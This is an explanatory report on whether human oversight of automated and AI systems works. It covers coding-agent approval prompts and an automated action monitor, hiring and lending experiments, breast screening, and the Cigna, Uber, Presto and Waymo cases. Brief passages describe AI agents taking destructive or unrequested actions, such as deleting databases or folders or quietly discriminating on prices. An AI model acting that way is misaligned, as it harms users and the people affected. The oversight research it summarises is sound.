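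The sample included 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported more approvals without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action. By contrast, the developers in the interviews described earlier checked more thoroughly when a mistake could break their colleagues' work.

The survey is too weak to settle the matter. It relied on volunteers, and the researchers discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too fast or more than once. Developers of safety-critical systems may also worry less about a single command because they have other protections, such as separate testing before release. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people check more carefully whenever strangers could get hurt.

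Anthropic has since removed most of these prompts. In August 2026 it began making "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a second piece of software checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

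The reasons for the change are partly commercial. Business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, and *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, describes human review as "the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours.

Anthropic also argues that auto mode is safer. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model scored the harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file would score 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. These examples mostly describe losses to the user's company, and it is unclear how the scale would treat an agent that quietly raised room prices for guests of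 one nationality.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions are not typical. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that people leave running longer. Willison agrees that software is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wants more independent confirmation of how well the software resists prompt injection.

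Public logs could let outsiders check some of these claims. *AgentLogs* (2026) records the user's request, the agent's written reasoning, every action with its result, and how much computing the agent used. A researcher can reconstruct what an agent did from these records, but can learn what the user wanted to prevent only if the user typed it.

Samples of logs can be skewed too. SWE-chat includes only developers who install a logging tool and save its records with their code, and *AgentLogs* warns that this favours successful sessions. A programmer who gives up after an agent deletes the wrong folder may never save the record. Many teams could not supply logs at all, since only 20% of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey reported logging or auditing their agents' actions.

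### What public bodies disclose

US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. For high-impact systems, these cover the safeguards that memorandum M-25-21 requires, such as testing, monitoring, staff training and a way to appeal. An entry can show that an agency has a safeguard without showing whom it is for. Agencies must justify waiving a safeguard in writing, but when they keep one, they do not have to explain what the overseer should prevent.

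The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard applies mainly to central government. Public bodies must describe how a tool fits into their work, what people decide and review, what training those people need and how the public can appeal. They also list the tool's risks and how they reduce them, which is where the purpose of oversight is most likely to appear.

Suppose a department uses software to flag benefit claims that may be fraudulent, and a caseworker reviews each flag. The department might list this review as a protection for honest claimants, whose money could be delayed, or for public money, which could be lost to missed fraud. If it writes only that a human makes the final decision, the review could be meant for either purpose.

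In both countries, public bodies write their own entries, and neither system requires them to publish how often reviewers change an outcome. Two departments could therefore publish the same description of their oversight even if caseworkers overturn a third of the flags in one and none in the other.

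## What experiments show about overseers

An experiment can show whether caseworkers notice wrong flags, which a department's published entry cannot. Researchers choose the advice each overseer receives, so they know which advice is wrong or unfair and can count how often the overseer corrects it. In two large experiments on hiring and lending, overseers did little to stop discrimination. Overseers' effect on accuracy depends heavily on whether they are better at the task than the AI. The most encouraging result comes from a trial of breast screening, in which radiologists did far less reading without missing more cancers.

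### Fair and discriminatory advice

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would resist an AI system that discriminated and accept one that did not. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

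The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, then received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay. The HR professionals had to hire people who would solve many sums, and the bankers had to lend to people who would repay a lot. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, knowing each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose did well.

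About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others saw grades from one of two AI systems. The "generic" system favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, while the "fair" system ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told the professionals which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems equally often, but neither very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

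The generic system nevertheless influenced whom they chose. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women, picking the woman about 54% of the time when the applicants were otherwise similar. The fair system removed this preference. According to the paper, the generic system turned it into a bias against women. The results chapter of the longer report, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), makes a narrower claim, that this bias emerges mainly among male professionals. The effect on nationality is clearer. The generic system made professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the change was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias without AI.

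A good overseer would have disregarded the generic system's grades for gender and nationality and used the rest. These professionals instead disregarded much of the AI's advice, whether or not it was discriminatory. They rejected almost half of its strongest recommendations, which would make them look vigilant in a company's records, but they still let much of the discrimination through. They also rated the two systems as equally fair, despite the warning.

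Oversight can also add bias. German professionals preferred German applicants when they decided alone, and still did when they used the fair system, which had no such preference.

### The employer's interests

The paper also reports that the professionals would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. This finding comes from interviews with 13 volunteers from the experiment, some of whom also attended workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. One banker, whom Gaudeul and colleagues quote in the longer report, said that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people". Some interviewees would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy.

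These interviews are reasonable evidence that employers' norms influence what overseers think they should correct. They do not show that such norms shaped the overrides in the experiment, because the researchers did not vary the employer's instructions. The professionals were choosing for a small personal reward, and their overrides did not serve profit or fairness very well. Most would have earned more by always following either AI system.

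### Biased advice about equally good candidates

People followed the AI much more closely in an experiment at the University of Washington. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 American adults to pick three of five job candidates to interview, with four minutes to read the CVs. Four of the candidates were equally well qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant. The AI never recommended the fifth candidate, who was plainly unsuitable.

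Each participant did this four times, first without AI and then with simulated AI advice that was balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models ranked similar CVs. The results below are for high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner.

| AI advice | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants chose mostly White candidates |
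|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants reproduced its preferences almost exactly. They resisted a little when the bias was severe, but still followed it about nine times out of ten. Even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as low quality were about 45% less likely to prefer White candidates when the AI was severely biased against those candidates than when they had no advice.

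Several differences could explain why these American participants followed the AI so much more than the European professionals did. The Americans were choosing among equally good candidates under time pressure, so they could use the recommendation to break ties. The researchers did not warn them about bias and told them that the study was about efficiency and whether AI agreed with people. They were also members of the public, and most had little hiring experience. The European professionals chose between applicants who differed in many ways, and they saw a grade for each characteristic the AI had used.

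The experiments therefore don't show that overseers always defer to AI or always distrust it. In all of them, unfair advice made people's decisions less fair, whether they followed most of it or only a little.

### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the main overview of experiments on the technical aim. It combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but a little under a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

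The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed both, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. A likely reason is that people who know a task well can tell when the AI is wrong, whereas people who know it less well replace correct outputs with their own mistakes. If so, as AI improves, a human who can override every output will lower accuracy on more tasks.

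The European hiring and lending experiment belongs in that group. The longer report compares the applicants the professionals chose with those the AI recommended.

| Who chose | Average repaid on a loan of 100 | Average sums solved by the person hired |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Professionals with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
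| Generic AI alone | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Fair AI alone | 114.9 | 61.2 |

The professionals in this experiment did no better with AI than without it, and no better than if they had picked applicants at random. The fair system's recommendations were worth about 5 units per loan less than the generic system's. But a bank that always followed the fair system, which gave no weight to gender or nationality, would have earned more and made fairer decisions than one whose staff overrode it.

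The gap is probably smaller in reality. Gaudeul and colleagues did not test their AI on a separate set of applicants, and they acknowledge that it might do worse with new people. Solving sums is also a poor stand-in for a job. A recruiter may notice things about a candidate for branch manager that software would miss, but someone's age and education hardly help anyone guess how fast they add up.

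Doctors given a general-purpose language model showed a similar pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which doctors reasoned about written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The doctors evidently left a lot of good advice unused. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the trial is weak evidence about today's far more capable models, or about doctors with years of practice using them. A high score on written cases doesn't mean that a model could safely replace a doctor, who also has to get the facts from a patient.

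Some individuals do improve on the AI. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, includes a study in which a subset of judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. An organisation might gain a good deal by finding out which of its overseers can do the same, instead of giving everyone the same power to override the AI.

### Breast screening with fewer readings

The best test of whether an organisation can save labour on human checking without making people less safe comes from Sweden. In standard breast screening there, two radiologists read every mammogram. Double reading catches more cancers but is hard to sustain in several countries because they have too few experienced breast radiologists, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*.

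The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software estimated each woman's risk of cancer and highlighted suspicious areas. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the scans rated low or intermediate risk, and two read those rated high risk.

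This reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Sánchez. Standard reading takes two readings per scan, so the reduction implies an average of about 1.1. Most women therefore had their scan read by one radiologist instead of two.

The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a woman's screening has missed them and before her next round, or within two years. If the software made radiologists careless, they would miss more cancers at screening, and interval cancers would increase. The figures below for cancers detected and reading work come from Sánchez, and the rest come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

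| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading work | 44% less | – |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if it raised interval cancers by less than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial shows that AI support was not much worse on this measure, but it does not show that it was better. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates this result by saying that AI support "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. The increase in cancers detected at screening is much firmer evidence of a benefit.

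MASAI did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Some of the extra cancers detected could be of this kind, so detecting more is not necessarily safer.

The trial also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists contributed. But it does show that human checking need not be spread evenly. The health service reserved its second radiologist for the scans where a second opinion was most likely to help. The health service could also find out whether this was safe, because missed cancers are eventually discovered, unlike most wrongful rejections at the bank.

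### How accuracy can improve while discrimination remains

Suppose that 500 men and 500 women apply to the bank, all of them suitable, and its software wrongly rejects 150. It rejects 40 men and 40 women because its parser misread their CVs, and another 10 men and 60 women because it penalises career breaks. The recruiter notices all the misread CVs because the extracted facts are garbled, but accepts the low scores for career breaks because each one seems plausible.

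The recruiter's corrections cut wrongful rejections from 15% to 7%, which is good technical work and helps 80 people. But the software alone wrongly rejected twice as many women as men, and with the corrections the bank wrongly rejects six times as many. Researchers who measured only accuracy would count this oversight as a success.

A single case rarely reveals discrimination. In the University of Washington experiment, anyone who picked two White candidates and one Black candidate made a defensible choice, since all three could do the job. The choices were unfair only as a pattern across many decisions. The employer would have interviewed three good candidates either way, so an overseer who looked only for bad hires would have found no reason to intervene.

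Real risk assessments have produced the same split between aims. *Man and machine* summarises a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people predicted criminal defendants' behaviour with or without an algorithm's advice. The advice made their predictions more accurate, though still less accurate than the algorithm's own, and reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants. But among high-risk defendants, it affected the two groups differently. Green's later critique of oversight policies draws on such findings.

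An overseer needs figures for many decisions to see a pattern, which is why Gaube and colleagues give fairness between groups as an example of what longer-term oversight can monitor. If the software shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women, the bank would need about 850 applicants of each sex for an 80% chance of distinguishing this gap from random variation by the usual statistical standard. A recruiter who reads 40 CVs a day could not notice the gap from memory, but a program could calculate it from the bank's records in seconds. Someone would then have to check whether the gap has a fair explanation, such as a difference in qualifications.

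### What happens when researchers try to help overseers

Training is the most obvious remedy, and it appeals to employers because the AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. The evidence that it works is weak. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test, which some employers use in bias training, before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Taking it first raised the selection of Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs by about 13%. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, so the 13% is only a rough estimate. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the main change was that participants chose them less often for low-status jobs.

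Knowing about AI may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's incorrect advice misled doctors trained in AI literacy. The trial shows that a training certificate is poor evidence that an overseer will catch errors, but because it included only trained doctors, it cannot show whether the training helped a little or not at all.

Explaining an AI's recommendations to overseers has had mixed results. The European professionals saw how much each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade, yet they followed discriminatory advice just as often as fair advice. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, describes another experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

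Explanations that deal directly with fairness may do better. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal training to grant or deny parole. To remove bias from the cases, the researchers assigned the same criminal histories to Black and white men and women seeking parole. Participants decided alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of how ethnically biased the AI might be.

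Participants treated both ethnic groups and both sexes more equally with the charts than when they decided alone. But this was only a marginal improvement over AI recommendations without charts, so much of the benefit may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had deliberately balanced. The charts did not significantly reduce automation bias, and they made the system harder to use.

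The researchers also generated the charts' bias scores at random. The experiment therefore shows that a reminder about bias can make people behave more fairly, but not that it helps them recognise which recommendations are biased. At the bank, a permanent warning might have the same effect for a week before people stop noticing it.

Another remedy is to have people form their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 participants, along with two other ways of making people think, including a delay before the AI's answer appeared. Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice compared with showing an explanation alone, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An employer that lets its staff choose their own software may end up with the least protective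 version.

A breast screening study called ScreenTrustCAD tested a stronger form of independence. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its risk score was high enough, a panel discussed the scan even if neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this worked better than conventional reading. The study doesn't isolate the value of hiding the AI's result from the radiologists, since it also added a reader. Unlike MASAI, it didn't reduce the number of readings.

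Planted errors could also help because people often miss rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this without any AI in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers who searched images of simulated luggage for tools missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A recruiter who checks software that is right 99% of the time is in a similar position. Planting errors, as Yin and colleagues suggest for reasons of pay, would make errors more common and might keep recruiters alert. But the luggage experiment is only indirect support, because spotting a misread CV or an unfair score is very different from spotting a tool in an image.

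How well reviewing a sample of past decisions works depends more on arithmetic than on psychology, so we can estimate it. Suppose 2% of the bank's rejections are wrongful and a second recruiter recognises 70% of those. A sample of 50 rejected CVs has only about a 50% chance of revealing even one wrongful rejection. A sample of 300 has a chance of nearly 99%, but takes 25 hours to read at five minutes per CV. A small sample can therefore reassure a bank while providing little evidence, especially if the second recruiter can see the first one's decision.

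### Laboratory overseers and real ones

Experiments also differ from oversight at work in ways that limit these findings. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that much of the empirical research relies on mostly artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. On fairness, Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study hiring, write that experiments comparing people, AI and the two together are still scarce.

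The stakes in these experiments are usually tiny. In the European experiment, an applicant whom nobody hired missed out on €4.30, and an HR professional whose chosen applicant solved five more sums gained about 86 cents. Real recruiters might take more care because their decisions affect people's livelihoods. They might also take less, since they may have 200 CVs to read, a manager waiting for the shortlist and no researcher watching.

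Experimenters also decide how often the AI is wrong. In the University of Washington experiment, each participant saw three sets of AI advice, two of them biased, whereas an overseer at work might see a serious error once a month. Frequent errors give participants more chances to become suspicious, so overseers may do better in the experiment than they would at work. MASAI avoided this problem because it used real patients, fewer than 1% of whom had cancer.

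A single session can't show what happens after months of use. Overseers might learn where the software fails, or they might lose the skills they need to correct it. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, at clinics that had introduced AI. Doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so another change, such as in the mix of patients, could explain the drop. If the AI was the cause, relying on it weakens the skills of the people who are supposed to take over when it fails. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments that follow people as they use an algorithm repeatedly.

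Most of these studies also test a human in the loop, so they provide less evidence about a human over the loop. The hotel's revenue manager, who is over the loop, might be worse at catching a single bad price but better at noticing that guests from one country always pay more.

Neither hiring experiment varied what overseers stood to gain, which is the biggest gap in the evidence on whose interests oversight serves. The University of Washington paid a fixed fee, and the Joint Research Centre rewarded all its professionals for the applicants' performance and none for fairness. A more direct test would give three groups of recruiters the same biased software, and pay one group for strong hires, one for filling posts quickly and one for treating equally qualified applicants alike. If the group paid for equal treatment corrected far more of the bias, what employers reward would explain much of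 the failure in the existing experiments. If all three groups did equally badly, better incentives would not be enough, and the bank would have to fix the software or use it differently.

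## What court rulings and company disclosures reveal

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but lawsuits, official inquiries and company filings describe real overseers whose employers had money at stake. When aims conflicted, the employers usually prioritized speed, cost or uninterrupted service, at least until a court or regulator stepped in.

The strength of the evidence varies. A court's findings have withstood the other side's objections. Regulators also hear from the company, but a court may later overturn their findings. Companies choose what to disclose, so their disclosures are most convincing when they make the company look bad. An allegation gives only one side's account of what happened.

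### 300,000 refusals in 100 hours

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated how Cigna, a large American health insurer, refused certain claims. Its PXDX system checked whether the diagnosis code on a claim matched the test or procedure billed. When they did not match, a Cigna doctor signed a refusal on the grounds that the treatment was not medically necessary. Citing internal spreadsheets, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors refused 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

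At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 decisions take 100 hours. At three minutes each, the length of a full check in the worked model, they would take 15,000 hours. According to Becker's, in *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, doctors allegedly signed off refusals in groups, so the average does not mean that they looked at each file individually. A doctor who spent a minute on a batch of 50 would average 1.2 seconds per file, which is too little time to read a medical record.

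Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct codes. The company has also said that the tool is simple code matching rather than AI, and that it doesn't deny anyone care because it checks claims after treatment. Patients may still have to pay the bill if their claim is denied.

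Faster payment is a benefit when the codes match, but it does not explain why the refusals had to be so fast. Cigna could have paid the matching claims automatically and had its doctors study the rest.

"We thought it might fall into a legal gray zone," a former official who helped conceive the system told ProPublica, adding that Cigna's legal department had approved the idea. California's former insurance commissioner, Dave Jones, found it hard to imagine that reviews lasting seconds complied with state law. If the law required a doctor's review, the doctors' signatures may have served mainly to make the refusals look lawful, which is a business aim. This is an inference that rests partly on one unnamed person's recollection.

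Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. One alleges that her doctor ordered ultrasound scans because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer, and that Cigna refused to pay for them. In March 2025 the judge allowed parts of the case to continue. Judges assume at that stage that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had reviewed the claims properly.

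California has since passed SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. It bars health insurers from letting software refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified professional may make those decisions, after considering the patient's medical history and the treating clinician's recommendation. The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer cannot avoid it by arguing that code matching is not AI. It also covers reviews done after treatment. Texas and Arizona passed laws with a similar purpose in 2025.

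SB 1120 requires the reviewing doctor to consider the patient's history but sets no minimum time, so an inspector would have to judge from the records whether the doctor actually did so. That would be easy if reviews averaged 1.2 seconds and harder if they averaged 40. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover many American workers.

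### A review that Uber could not prove

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, did not apply because people had taken part in these decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, Uber told the court that software first looked for signs of fraud and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber's protocols required these employees to consider facts beyond the software's output.

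The court found that the decisions about three of the drivers were solely automated. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. The risk team worked in Kraków, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court described the reviews as not much more than "a purely symbolic act", although a lower court had accepted them as genuine. The quotation comes from Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer.

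The court found only that Uber had failed to show that the work of its staff in Kraków made a difference. It did not establish that they clicked without reading. A company with careful reviewers and poor records could lose for the same reason.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which the court found made it plausible enough that a person had really intervened. An interview is better evidence of human intervention than a protocol, because it gives the reviewer information that the software lacks. It does not show that the reviewer listened or that the driver had committed fraud.

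Because of the interview, that driver also received no explanation. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary by a Dutch legal researcher, criticises the court for limiting the right to information about a decision's logic to solely automated decisions. If an algorithm plays a crucial part in a decision, the driver has just as much reason to want an explanation when a person takes the final decision. Under the court's interpretation, involving a person can therefore exempt a company from explaining its software as well as from Article 22.

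Uber resisted explanations on business grounds, arguing that details of its fraud checks were trade secrets that competitors could exploit and fraudsters could use to avoid detection. The court accepted that a company may withhold some information, but found it disproportionate to refuse all of it. The drivers won on this point, but only after they had lost their income and gone to court twice. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, records that a court found in October 2023 that Uber had not complied with the order, which cost the company €584,000 in penalties.

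In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that worked on the case, the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in some driver deactivations. These included temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. The case began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France.

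Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026). The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that the company will appeal the fine, the second largest under the GDPR. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, an article by a consultant (Hennis, 2026), adds that the Dutch regulator considers the violations over and that Uber says people are now involved in these decisions.

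The 2026 fine is less useful than the 2023 ruling for judging how much human involvement is enough, because the court assessed actual reviewers while the regulator found none. Hennis, a consultant, proposes that reviewers need authority to disagree, an explanation of why the software flagged a particular person, and enough time and standing to object. These tests are sensible, but they are not the regulator's.

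The fine would have paid for more than 20 million hours of review at €40 an hour, so careful review would probably have cost much less. But the fine came six years after the complaint, and a manager with a quarterly budget may give little weight to a penalty that might arrive so much later.

The Dutch foundation WIE International brought a class action against Uber in 2026. Its summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, alleges that software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention. Economists working for the foundation estimate that 48% of the drivers in their Dutch data now earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. No court has tested these figures. Nobody could approve every ride before a driver accepts it, but an overseer could more easily look for patterns, such as a group of drivers whose pay keeps falling.

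### The people behind an automated drive-through

Cigna and Uber both said that people were involved in their decisions, and both faced accusations that those people did little. Presto Automation had the opposite problem. It sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders and told investors that the system eliminated human order taking.

In fact, people entered most of the orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes how the system worked. Speech recognition turned the customer's words into text, which appeared on the screen of a worker somewhere else, often in the Philippines or India. The worker entered the order, and the system read it back to the customer. Workers entered every order in the version of its own technology that Presto launched in September 2022, and about 70% of orders in a more advanced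 version that it began to test in June 2023.

Presto had also reported that at least 95% of orders needed no intervention, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff, not those by the workers abroad. In January 2023 an executive raised concerns internally that the company was advertising this accuracy "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work".

Presto Automation settled without admitting or denying the regulator's findings, but its own filings support the main points. In its *Prospectus Supplement No. 1* (2023), filed after it learned of the investigation, the company disclosed that human agents "enter, review, validate and correct orders" and that it had 149 contractors, mostly such agents.

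Presto called this work "human oversight" and considered it a competitive advantage, partly because it made orders more accurate than competing systems did. In Baum and Laux's terms, however, the workers were a gate. In the original version, they did the job that the software was supposed to do, and there would have been no orders without them. Guests did not know that the workers were there.

The workers' main purpose was to keep the service accurate and fast. In a message from January 2022, an executive wrote that with humans in the loop "accuracy is not a major concern". Diners also benefited, because they got the food they had asked for, and corrections might sometimes have protected their safety. If a customer with a peanut allergy asks for noodles without satay sauce and the software misses the word "without", a worker who corrects the order may prevent a trip to hospital. But judging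 workers on average accuracy gives them no more reason to catch that mistake than to catch a missing portion of fries.

The SEC acted because Presto had misled investors, not because diners had come to harm. It ordered Presto to stop breaking securities law and, after considering the company's poor finances, did not fine it. The order set no rules on how many workers Presto should employ or what they should check.

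Companies emphasise or play down their human reviewers depending on their audience. An insurer that needs a doctor's decision has reason to emphasise the doctor, while a company that sells automation has reason to say little about its staff. We can't learn what the reviewers do from either company's public description.

### How corrections become training data

Presto's workers were also there to help the software learn to take orders without them. Suppose a customer says, "Two chicken tacos, no onions, and make one of them beef," and the software produces an order for three tacos. A worker changes it to one chicken and one beef, both without onions. The company can then store the customer's words with the corrected order. After retraining on thousands of such pairs, the software may handle similar orders without a worker's help.

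In its 2023 annual report, Presto said that workers' input generated data to train its language software, and that it therefore expected to need less human support, "further improving our economics". Presto Automation (2024) later listed the number of human agents it needed as a risk to its costs. A worker's correction therefore got a customer the right meal, made the software more accurate and brought the company closer to employing fewer people.

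This can benefit everyone except perhaps the workers. A correction normally helps in only one case, but one that the software learns from can help thousands of later customers. At the bank, a recruiter who fixes the facts extracted from a two-column CV could help the supplier repair its parser for every employer that uses it.

The same process can also spread mistakes. Suppose the software gets 50 orders in 1,000 wrong and a tired worker corrects 40 of them. If the company treats every order the worker approved as correct, the other ten errors go into the training data as right answers. At the bank, software trained on the recruiter's approvals would learn to keep penalizing career breaks, and the bank could cite years of human agreement as evidence that its ranking is sound.

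Training on corrections therefore teaches the software to avoid the faults that overseers look for. If they look only for technical faults, an unfair pattern that nobody corrects may become harder to remove. Companies can limit this by having independent reviewers check a random sample of approved outputs before training on them, but a company that uses corrections mainly to cut its staff may be reluctant to pay for that.

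### Seventy agents for 3,000 robotaxis

Robotaxi companies also employ remote assistance agents, who advise a car on request when its software cannot determine how to proceed, for example because roadworks block its lane. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, has about 70 of these agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

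At this ratio, if all 3,000 cars are running and each agent helps one car at a time, the average car can get at most 84 seconds of help an hour. So the agents cannot watch every car continuously, and mostly respond to requests from the cars. The ratio does not show how often they intervene, because 84 seconds could be one long exchange or a dozen short ones.

Waymo says that its remote agents advise the car but do not drive it. In a February 2026 letter, it told Senator Edward Markey that some staff in the US could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to get out of a lane, but had never done so outside training (Reuters, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). Tesla disclosed that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

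Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies developing self-driving vehicles, and none would disclose how often remote staff step in, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Markey wants stricter rules, so the report's interpretation is not neutral, but it draws on the companies' own letters. The refusals don't prove that interventions are frequent. But companies can publish such figures. In 2023 Cruise, a rival that has since closed its robotaxi service, said its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time.

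Most of this work keeps the service going. A robotaxi stuck behind a badly parked lorry earns nothing and annoys its passenger, and an agent can solve both problems by suggesting a way round. Several companies told Markey that a car that loses contact with its agents is designed to reach a safe state, typically by pulling over. Losing contact then delays the journey rather than causing a crash, provided that the car can find a safe place to stop.

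Keeping cars moving can also protect other people, because a stopped car may block an ambulance. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo later disclosed that its cars had sent so many requests for confirmation at dark junctions that a backlog built up, and that the delays added to congestion. The number of agents had probably seemed sufficient on ordinary days. Extra agents for rare emergencies would cost Waymo money every day, while much of the benefit would go to drivers and bus passengers who would otherwise be stuck behind its cars.

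Some agents do work that is more clearly about safety. Waymo's US-based emergency response team deals with collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing.

Continuity and safety can also conflict. Markey's office cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Children were boarding the bus. If the agent had not answered, the car might have waited. The companies had all assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car acted on it.

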